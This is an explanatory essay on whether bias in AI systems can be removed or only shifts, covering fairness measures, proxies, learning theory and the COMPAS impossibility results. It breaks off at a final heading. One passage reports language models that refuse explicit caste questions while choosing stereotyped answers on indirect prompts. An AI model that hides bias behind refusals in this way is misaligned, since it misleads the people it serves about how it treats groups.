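# Can bias be removed from AI, or does it only shift in another direction?

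## What do "bias" and "removing bias" mean for an AI system?

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means that it treats some groups of people worse than others. Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use AI to rank or screen people, and researchers have found systems that disadvantaged people because of their sex, race or age. Developers have many techniques for correcting this, but people disagree about whether the techniques remove bias or only shift it in another direction.

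Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a foresight office of the Canadian government, wrote that bias may be impossible to eliminate. Training data often carries bias that is hard to fix, and controlling a model's results causes other problems. For example, a model that learns to discard racially sensitive wording might leave out important information about slavery or the Holocaust. Kush Varshney, who led an IBM team that built a toolkit for correcting bias, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that eliminating bias completely is almost impossible, but that people who set out to reduce it can do so.

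Others treat bias as a fault in the data. In 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses the exchange to show how people talk past one another about bias. LeCun meant that the data caused the bias and that changing the data would fix it. But his example also supports the view that bias only shifts, since the retrained tool would get white faces wrong instead.

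Some of this disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it comes from the word "bias", which has at least four meanings.

### Four senses of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error. In Stinson's example, a sample of people averages 210 cm in height while the whole population averages 170 cm, so the estimate has a bias of 40 cm. Random errors tend to cancel out as data accumulates, but systematic error does not, though a better sample can often reduce it.

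Bias can also mean a group gap, which is a difference between two groups in how often a system selects them or makes errors about them. A group gap is not necessarily an error or morally wrong. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that prioritizes older adults over younger ones for flu shots. Most people would want this gap because flu is more dangerous to older adults.

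A third meaning is departure from a moral or legal norm. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) illustrates it with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die cheats the other players. A class might instead build an identical die for a challenge in which the teacher rewards sixes and allows any method. The die has the same statistical tendency in both cases, but only the gambler breaks a norm.

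Finally, computer scientists use "inductive bias" for the assumptions that any learner needs to generalise. Many different rules fit any set of past cases but give different predictions for the next one, so a learner has to prefer one on some other ground, such as simplicity. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no such preference could only repeat its training examples, and *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) restates his argument.

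Whether bias can be removed depends on what the word means. Inductive bias cannot be removed, because a system without it would not work. A measured gap between groups can fall to zero. Arguments that bias is ineradicable sometimes switch between these two meanings. Ghosh and Wilson hold that removing all bias from a language model is impossible, but they count any leaning or opinion as bias. Emory and Grossman likewise write that nobody can simply remove bias from a working system, because a system needs tendencies to function. Both points are sound, but a bank cannot use them to determine whether it can close the gap between its black and white loan applicants.

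Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from four leading venues over ten years and found that 155 of them, or 82%, never defined the term. Of these, 61 gave examples instead, and the other 94 gave only a mathematical score. Two papers can therefore both report that they "reduced bias" even though they measured unrelated things. Below, "bias" without a qualifier means a gap between groups that somebody has a moral or legal reason to object to.

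### From past records to a decision

A prediction model learns from records of past cases. Each record holds inputs, such as income or length of residence, and a label, the recorded answer the model should learn to predict. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new case a score, and its operators choose a threshold above which a score triggers some action. For instance, the city of Amsterdam built a welfare model that used 15 inputs and sent any application scoring above 0.56 to a human investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

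The label deserves the most suspicion. Amsterdam took its labels from past investigations, so they recorded what caseworkers had concluded, and caseworkers can be wrong about some groups more often than others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much damage such labels do. They took a standard dataset in which a model predicts who earns more than $50,000, and relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. When they tested the model on unaltered records, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners it correctly identified had risen from 0.08 to 0.21. The gap was also 0.21 when they left every woman out of the training data and kept the labels intact. When they relabelled all the high-earning women, it reached 0.55.

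A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained differently. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and norms of conduct, using example answers and ratings of its own answers. Nobody gives it labels for hiring or lending, so an employer who asks it to rate a résumé relies on whatever associations it learned in those two stages.

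Many of the associations form early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of small open models, taken at different points in training. It tested, for example, whether a model found it more probable that Italy is full of lazy people than that it is full of diligent people. In one model with a billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, then stayed roughly level, including through post-training. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and sentence probabilities don't directly show how a model would make decisions such as whom to hire.

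Debiasing can take place at three points:

- **Data.** Developers can add missing groups, correct labels or change how much each record counts. A technique called reweighing gives extra weight to past cases in which members of the disadvantaged group received the good outcome. For a language model, developers can filter the pre-training text.
- **Training.** Developers can change the goal of training so that the model pays a penalty for a group gap as well as for inaccuracy. The post-training of a language model belongs here too.
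- **Output.** Operators can leave the model alone and adjust its scores, thresholds or answers afterwards.

Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, adds the choice of whether to use AI for the task at all, a decision made outside the model.

### Proxies

Deleting a protected characteristic, meaning a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, rarely removes bias, because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan records that omit skin colour. If postcode correlates with racial origin, the model can still treat racial groups differently through the postcode.

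Almost anything can be a proxy for race, even the first letter of a surname. Stinson calculated from US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

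Proxies can also reveal more in combination. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict each person's sex from the remaining columns of the income dataset. Given one man and one woman at random, it correctly identified which was which about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With chest X-rays the figure was above 99%. For race in a dataset on reoffending it was only 69%, and the falsified labels did little to widen the gap there. The two problems compound each other, because a model can learn a prejudice in its labels only if its inputs indicate whom the prejudice is against.

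Developers can delete some proxies as well, but many are useful for the decision itself. A borrower's postcode, for example, may be linked to their finances as well as their race. More thorough methods try to remove group information from the model's internal representation of each person. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods and found that none removed the information completely.

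### Measuring a gap

Suppose a model screens 100 people in each of two groups and flags some for a fraud investigation. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and had committed fraud | 12 | 28 |
| Flagged, but innocent | 8 | 12 |
| Not flagged, but had committed fraud | 8 | 12 |
| Not flagged, and innocent | 72 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the property in question, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The same counts give four measures, calculated with formulas that Lighthouse Reports also uses.

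| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | innocent people flagged ÷ all innocent people | 10% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | innocent people flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 40% | 30% |
| False positive share | innocent people flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 8% | 12% |

An innocent member of group B is twice as likely to face an investigation as an innocent member of group A, but a flag against a member of group A is more likely to be a mistake. For the same model, three of the measures show a gap against group B, while the false discovery rate shows one against group A. When base rates differ, closing one of these gaps can open another.

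All the measures except the selection rate require someone to know who was really innocent. A paired test avoids this by submitting two cases that differ only in a protected characteristic and comparing the results. The method grew out of résumé audits of human employers. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports one such audit, in which researchers sent 36,880 fictitious applications to 9,220 job postings under names that signalled race and sex. They generated the résumés at random, so they compared averages over many applications rather than exactly matched pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a paired version in which language models score matched profiles under distinctively black and distinctively white names.

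A paired test changes only the name and keeps the two cases otherwise identical, so it isolates the effect of the name, and the sign of the result shows which group gains. Because only the name changes, the test can miss bias that depends on other details. For example, a model could score both names equally and still mark down everyone from certain postcodes.

### Four ways for bias to shift

The simplest kind is reversal, in which the gap on the same characteristic favours the opposite group after debiasing. IEEE Spectrum describes an IBM demonstration on data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, in which reweighing greatly reduced the gap between the sexes and reversed the gap between races. The bias in Amsterdam's corrected welfare model also reversed when the city tried it on live applications.

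Spillover occurs when debiasing on one characteristic widens or narrows the gap on another. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from the discussion site Reddit. Without Reddit, scores for gender stereotypes were closer to neutral on both tests, but scores were higher for religion on one test and for physical appearance on the other. Chance may explain part of this, since the physical-appearance score varied by 19 percentage points among ten smaller models that differed only in their random training seed.

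Reducing bias on one measure can also increase it on another. Parikh and colleagues deleted half the positive cases of the group with the lower base rate from a benchmark dataset called Dutch, to widen the difference between the groups. They then removed nearly all group information from a model trained on the altered data. The gap in selection rates fell from 0.30 to 0.01, which would look like success on that measure alone, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

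The hardest shift to detect is from open to hidden bias. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a model that refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar, members of a high and a low Indian caste, should lead a temple committee. Asked to fill in the blank in a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred", it chooses the Brahmin. Across seven models, the refusal rate was 13.6% when a prompt tied a race to a bad trait and 3.4% when it tied one to a good trait. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues work for a company that sells AI security, and their figures show less concealment than their title suggests, because when the models did answer the open questions about who should lead, 98% of their choices were stereotyped. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found almost no bias in the closed commercial models it tested, even where the prompts only hinted at a person's group.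 Debiasing can therefore produce hidden bias, but does not always do so. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a different hidden problem, in which a model avoids judging members of a protected group unfairly by discarding the information they report about themselves.

### When bias has been reduced

These possibilities suggest a two-part test. Bias has been reduced if the targeted gap falls towards zero and no comparable gap grows for other characteristics, on other measures or in less obvious versions of the same task. "Comparable" means similar in size and in its consequences for people, so a one-point rise that could be chance does not cancel a twenty-point fall. Nobody can measure every gap, so a pass applies only to the gaps someone checked.

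A system can also pass a fairness test by levelling down, which means closing the gap by making the favoured group worse off without helping anyone. A lender, for example, can equalise approval rates by rejecting more applicants from the favoured group without approving any more from the other.

A correction can shrink a gap between groups, reverse it, or do both. Suppose a hiring model selects men at a rate 10 percentage points higher than women. One correction cuts the men's lead to 2 points, a second leaves women 2 points ahead, and a third leaves women 10 points ahead. The first shrinks the gap, the second reverses it and shrinks it to a fifth of its original size, and the third reverses it at full size. All three could be reported as a "shift towards women", and readers can tell them apart only if they know the size and direction of the gap before and after the correction.

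## Must an automated decision copy either past decisions or its designers' choices?

Some people believe that debiasing can only ever shift bias, because of where automated systems get their rules. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every rule that an automated system applies comes either from past decisions in its data or from constraints that people impose on it.
2. A rule that comes from past decisions repeats the bias in those decisions.
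3. A rule that comes from imposed constraints carries the values of the people who chose them.
4. A rule that carries somebody's values is biased.
5. So every automated rule is biased, and debiasing only swaps one bias for another.

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on its managers' past decisions, and the model learns to prefer men, as the managers did. The employer then requires the model to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. According to the argument, the employer has replaced the managers' bias with its own opinion about how many women should be on the shortlist.

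The fourth premise is easy to miss, but without it the third shows only that designers have values, which nobody disputes. The conclusion also requires the new bias to be about as bad as the old one, since otherwise replacing the old bias could be an improvement.

Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that all understanding starts from prejudgements formed by history and culture. If all knowledge reflects somebody's position, Lockwood argues, no AI system can be free of bias. Lockwood argues that developers should still make a system's bias visible, let the people it affects contest it, and deliberately add more perspectives.

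### Support for the argument

*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) summarises the three categories in Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's influential 1996 list of the sources of bias in computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from society, institutions or individuals who influence the design, and it can enter a system without anyone intending it. Technical bias comes from how designers solve technical problems, such as turning a human quality into a number. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because the users differ from those the designers expected. For example, American educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage pupils from cultures that favour cooperation.

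Preexisting bias fits the argument well because it covers both past practice and designers' prejudices, but technical bias fits less well. One example in the workshop report is a voting machine that displayed its text well above eye level for some shorter voters, who tend to be women, especially elderly women. Its designers could have made this mistake without copying a past decision or disliking short people. If the height of the text counts as a designer's choice, the argument's third premise fails, because an oversight does not express anyone's values. The designers could also lower the text without harming anyone else, since tall voters would still be able to read it.

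Machine learning theory gives the first premise more support. Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs some preference among the rules that fit its data. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s showed that no such preference is better than any other when averaged over all possible situations. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied this even to cross-validation, a standard method that tests several learners on held-back data and picks the one with the fewest errors. Under the same averaging, this method does no better than picking the learner with the most errors.

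In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it tasted on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories. The table shows how many errors two methods make in each. The first method always guesses "tasty". The second guesses "tasty" on the first day, and after that guesses that breakfast will taste the same as it did the day before.

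| What happened | Errors from "always tasty" | Errors from "same as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each of the 128 possible methods, including these two, gets 12 of the 24 predictions wrong. Each method is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, and right on only some days in the other six.

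This average treats all eight histories as equally probable. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because earlier breakfasts would then carry no information about the next one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets compress well, while almost all data generated under the theorem's assumption do not. Data that compress well contain regularities, so a learner that favors the right kind of regularity can do well on many real problems.

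Designers influence every learned rule because they have to choose the assumptions a learning algorithm uses, for example by choosing a type of model. But a preference for simple patterns does not in itself favor men over women. It can harm a minority if one simple rule fits most people well and that minority badly, and developers can check for this by measuring the errors in each group.

### When the data cannot settle how much to correct

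Designers face a harder choice when deciding whether the data measure people accurately. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from its measurement. A college might want students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but nobody can observe grit directly. The college sees only questionnaire scores and has to assume something about how they relate to grit.

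Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores reflect the quality accurately, apart from small errors. Under "we're all equal", every group has nearly the same distribution of the quality, so any large difference in scores between groups comes from the measurement.

The same correction can remove bias under one worldview and create it under the other. Suppose group A averages 600 points on a college's admissions test and group B averages 550. The college can leave the scores alone or add 50 points to everyone in group B.

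| True difference in ability | Scores left alone | 50 points added to group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points, as the test shows | No bias | 50 points against group A |
| None | 50 points against group B | No bias |
| 20 points | 30 points against group B | 20 points against group A |

Friedler and colleagues reach the same results in general form. Giving similar decisions to people with similar scores is fair if the scores are accurate, and equalising outcomes between the groups avoids discrimination if the groups are in fact equal. If the groups differ and the test exaggerates the difference, each policy discriminates against a different group. Strictly speaking, yes-or-no decisions cannot be fair to individuals even with accurate scores, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the cutoff get opposite decisions.

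This is good support for the claim that debiasing swaps one bias for another. A college that adds the 50 points acts on a belief about something it cannot observe, and if the belief is wrong, it treats group A unfairly. But the table also shows that the claim goes too far. In the last row, adding 30 points would remove the bias, and adding 50 reverses it but still shrinks it from 30 points to 20. The college does not know which row it is in, but that uncertainty does not make the bias impossible to reduce.

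Evidence can reduce the uncertainty. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African-American students. This is a reason to doubt that the scores measure ability as well for those students as for others.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim, which no such evidence could settle. On this version, groups may really differ in the quality at the time of the decision, but the college should disregard the difference because it comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as how good their local school is. Whether to accept this depends on what college admissions are for. A college that wants to admit the students with the highest current achievement will answer differently from one that wants to equalise opportunities between social classes.

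### Labels that record what happened

The first premise leaves out a common kind of label. A bank can train a model on whether its borrowers repaid their loans, and a college can train one on whether its students passed. A repayment is neither a loan officer's decision nor a preference of the model's designer. If the officers used to underestimate how likely women were to repay, a model trained on the women's repayments could correct that mistake.

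People still choose which outcome to measure, and the choice can matter a great deal. Changing the outcome that an American health-care model was trained to predict greatly reduced a racial gap. Some outcomes also depend on other people's decisions. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers models that predict reoffending. If police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the records will show more reoffending in that group even if the two groups reoffend equally often, and usually nobody can measure the true rates to check.

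Even data from physical measurements can underrepresent some people. Stinson discusses Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to help a city decide which roads to repair. The app recorded jolts rather than opinions, but people in wealthy neighbourhoods were more likely to own smartphones, so poorer neighbourhoods sent fewer reports.

An outcome label therefore does not guarantee an unbiased rule, but it gives the rule a third possible source, which can contradict both the past decision-makers and the model's designers.

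Past decisions can still affect a model trained on outcomes, because outcomes are usually known only for people whom somebody selected. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A defender of the argument might raise this point, but the effect on the model can be the opposite of what the second premise implies.

### How a model can favour the group that police target

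*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) examines what happens when a model learns from searches by biased police. An example with invented numbers illustrates the result.

Imagine two groups of 100 people who look identical in police records. Officers also notice behaviour that the records omit. Based on that behaviour, 20 people in each group have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, 30 have a 20% chance and 50 have a 4% chance. So on average, 18 people in each group carry contraband.

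The officers are biased against group B. They search a member of group A only if the chance of finding contraband is at least 40%, but they search a member of group B if it is at least 15%. They find contraband on 10 of the 20 people they search in group A (50%) and on 16 of the 50 they search in group B (32%). The bias lowers the success rate in group B because it leads the officers to search people they have less reason to suspect.

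A data scientist can use these records to train a model in three ways:

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has contraband | Only people whom police searched | 50% | 32% |
| Whether police search the person | Everyone | 20% | 50% |
| Whether police search the person and find contraband | Everyone | 10% | 16% |

If officers had applied group A's standard to both groups, the figures for group B would match those for group A. So the officers' bias makes group B look safer in a model that predicts contraband among the people searched, and more dangerous in the other two.

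A model that predicts searches learns to imitate the officers. Similarly, a model that an employer trains to predict whom its managers would hire learns to imitate the managers. The third model inherits the bias because it counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. Officers searched fewer people in group A, so they missed more of that group's contraband, and the model counts the people who carried it as innocent.

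Rambachan and Roth prove the result for any amount of bias. In their model, officers search a person when the probability of contraband is at least *c*, the cost of a search relative to the value of a find. For the group they are biased against, the threshold is *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures the bias. As *τ* rises, officers also search people who are less likely to have contraband, so the group's average success rate falls or stays the same. If *τ* is at least as large as *c*, they search everyone in the group, and the model learns the group's true rate, 18% in the example.

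The theorem compares one group under more biased and less biased police. It does not imply that the model will always rate the targeted group as safer than the other group. The model does so in the example because the two groups carry contraband equally often. Rambachan and Roth call their result "bias reversal", although their setup includes no attempt to remove bias.

The result requires that outcomes be available only for the people selected, that the decision-makers apply a different threshold to one group, and that they use information missing from the data. The outcomes must also be accurate. If officers planted evidence on members of group B or ignored contraband in group A, the labels would be false and the model could learn the bias in the usual way. This happened with the falsified income labels in Ceccon and colleagues' experiment.

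Deleting race from the inputs can change this result. If the other inputs reveal race perfectly, the model still becomes more favourable to the targeted group as the police become more biased. A perfect proxy for race would therefore help the group that the police mistreat, although proxies are usually seen as a route for discrimination. If the other inputs reveal race only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction, depending on whether the extra people searched because of bias resemble their own group or the other one in the recorded inputs.

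The same reasoning applies to hiring. If a manager demands more of black applicants than of white ones, the company hires fewer black people, but those it hires are better on average in ways that the application does not record. A model trained on employees' performance will predict higher performance for black applicants in general. The prediction becomes less accurate as the manager becomes more biased, but the error favours the people the manager mistreated. This does not explain why some language models favour black or female applicants, since nobody trained those models on a company's performance records.

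To test the theory, Rambachan and Roth used records of more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They kept only the stops in which officers had searched someone, and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the data. They then estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband and marked those below a threshold as not searched, setting the threshold lower for black people to imitate bias. Adding more bias put fewer black people in the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted contraband among those searched, but more when it predicted either of the other two labels. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic records, but not how police models in actual use behave, because Rambachan and Roth created the bias themselves.

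These results refute the second premise as a general rule, since a model can learn from biased decisions without repeating their bias. A defender of the premise could still make the weaker claim that past bias always distorts the model somehow. In the example, the model that predicts contraband overestimates the risk in both groups, and more so in group A.

But that distortion comes from people missing from the data, and better data could remove it. If officers searched a random sample of each group, a model trained on the results would estimate about 18% for both. Random searches would impose heavily on innocent people, but a bank could apply the same idea more acceptably by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

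### When is a choice a bias?

Under the fourth premise, any rule that reflects somebody's values is biased. Friedman and colleagues use a narrower definition, on which a computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Discrimination counts as bias in this sense only if it happens systematically and leads to an unfair outcome. Bias is then a departure from a norm of fair treatment, like the gambler's use of a weighted die in Emory and Grossman's example, so showing that someone made a choice is not enough to show bias.

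Stinson compares two cases in which people were sorted alphabetically. The Toronto school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, which left mostly Chinese-Canadian children waiting for a teacher. Stinson also once supervised a university mathematics exam whose organisers had divided the students among several halls by surname. Of about 80 students in the hall whose names began with Z, all but one were Asian, but nobody lost anything because every hall had decent lighting, sturdy desks and enough paper. The rule sorted people by race in both cases, but it was unfair only in the schools, where it also determined who got lessons.

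By contrast, Lockwood counts society's condemnation of human trafficking as a bias, and argues that removing all such biases from an AI system could cause serious harm. The warning is sensible, but Lockwood, like Ghosh and Wilson, uses "bias" very broadly, since a system that refuses to help traffickers does not treat them unfairly.

One objection is that people disagree about norms, so any choice will look like a bias to someone. This is a real difficulty in cases like the college's, where people with different worldviews would call opposite policies unfair, but it does not arise everywhere. In the experiment with falsified income labels, restoring the correct labels would also involve a choice to prefer accurate records to false ones, but it is hard to say whom that choice would be biased against.

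### Political neutrality and degrees of bias

A similar debate about political bias in chatbots suggests another reply to the argument. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. The ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. A moderate answer is also a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. There are technical obstacles too. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers can both be biased, and a chatbot that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer, because its answers vary by chance.

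Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do it. For instance, a chatbot can refuse to answer a political question, present every reasonable viewpoint, or label its answer as biased. Each method has drawbacks. A chatbot that refuses only one side's questions becomes biased overall, and someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Even a fact can look like an endorsement. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as a recommendation.

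The idea of approximating neutrality draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) connects this idea with John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. A government can avoid trying to promote one view of how to live, but its schools will inevitably make some views more popular than others. Rawls thought that neutrality of effect was impossible and that people should stop pursuing it. On this account, neutrality of aim can still be a reasonable goal even though neutrality of effect is out of reach.

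The same reply also applies to the last step of the main argument. Even if every automated rule had some bias, a correction that shrank a gap would do more than swap one bias for another. Friedman and colleagues took a similar view of computer systems in general, comparing freedom from bias to reliability and accuracy, which designers pursue even though they may never fully achieve them.

The reply has a limit, because "more" and "less" require a scale. Politics has no agreed neutral point, so people may not be able to agree which of two chatbots is closer to neutral. A gap between groups is easier to judge. Once an employer has chosen a measure, zero has a definite meaning, and anyone with the data can check whether a correction moved the gap towards it. People can still dispute the choice of measure, and someone who believes that the groups really differ may think a gap of zero is itself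 unfair. Comparing degrees of bias cannot settle that disagreement, but it can help when people care about several measures that cannot all reach zero together, because, as Dai and Xiao argue, a system may still come close on all of them.

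## Can a system be fair by every measure at once?

A system usually cannot be exactly fair by every measure at once. The best-known proofs of this came out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Their result is narrower than the claim that bias can only move, which people often cite them to support.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, and judges in some American courts see it when they decide whether to release someone before trial. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. ProPublica found that, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label (Green, 2022, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). It concluded that the tool was biased against black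 people.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. Other researchers found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, a property called calibration. Raghavan (2024) points out in *What Should We Do When Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the two sides disagreed about how to measure bias, not about the data.

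*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) separately showed that COMPAS could not have passed both sides' tests. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

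### Why unequal base rates cause a conflict

Chouldechova's proof uses an equation that holds within any group and relates the base rate (p) and the false positive rate (FPR) to two other measures. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the property being predicted, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the property whom the model flags.

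In a group of N people, pN have the property, and the model flags TPR × pN of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the total number of flags is TPR × pN ÷ PPV. The remaining share, 1 − PPV, are mistakes. The number of people wrongly flagged is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the property, gives the false positive rate:

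FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the first factor can differ between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The exceptions are models that never flag an innocent person or never flag a true case.

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) had been the same for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio ProPublica found was higher, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. The data count arrests, so unequal policing could account for some of the difference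 in base rates.

### What happens when a threshold changes

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 25% of group B are true cases. A model finds 60% of the true cases in each group, and 75% of the people it flags in each group are true cases. It flags 400 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 in group B, 50 of them wrongly. Since 500 people in group A and 750 in group B are not true cases, the false positive rates are 20% and 6.7%.

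The model's operators could equalise these rates by lowering the threshold for group B until the model wrongly flags 150 of the group's innocent members. The model would then also catch additional true cases, assumed to number 50 in the last column of the table.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 | 150 |
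| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The gap in false positive rates has closed, and the gap in selection rates has fallen from 20 percentage points to 5. However, the model now flags a larger share of the true cases in group B than in group A, and its flags are less reliable in group B. The size of these new gaps depends on the assumed 50 extra cases, but flags in group B would become less reliable whatever number was assumed. Even if the model flagged all 250 true cases in group B along with the 150 innocent people, only 62.5% of its flags there would be correct.

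If a flag leads to a fraud investigation, this correction is levelling down, because it exposes 100 more innocent people in group B to investigation without sparing anyone in group A.

The operators could instead raise the threshold for group A. Suppose the model then flags 200 people in that group, 33 of them wrongly. The false positive rates are now almost equal, and both selection rates are 20%. But the model finds only 33% of the true cases in group A, compared with 60% in group B. A fraud office might accept this because it spares 67 innocent people, but a hospital using the model to find patients who need treatment would miss 133 more sick people in group A.

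Using the same threshold for both groups does not avoid the problem. In a similar example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer missed cases at every shared threshold.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for models that give each person a probability of having some property. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the property. People who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

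The base rates from the example are enough to show why. Let *x* be the average score of people without the property and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

- In group A, 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5, so *x* = 1 − *y*.
- In group B, 0.75*x* + 0.25*y* = 0.25, so 3*x* = 1 − *y*.

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then *x* = 3*x*, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the property scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, so the model is perfect. The proof applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict.

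Equal selection rates conflict with the other goals too. Smola and Smola compare three requirements: scores with the same distribution in both groups, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful score can meet any two of them unless it is perfect. In Parikh and colleagues' experiment on the Dutch dataset, equal selection rates conflicted with equal error rates.

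### What the theorems do not show

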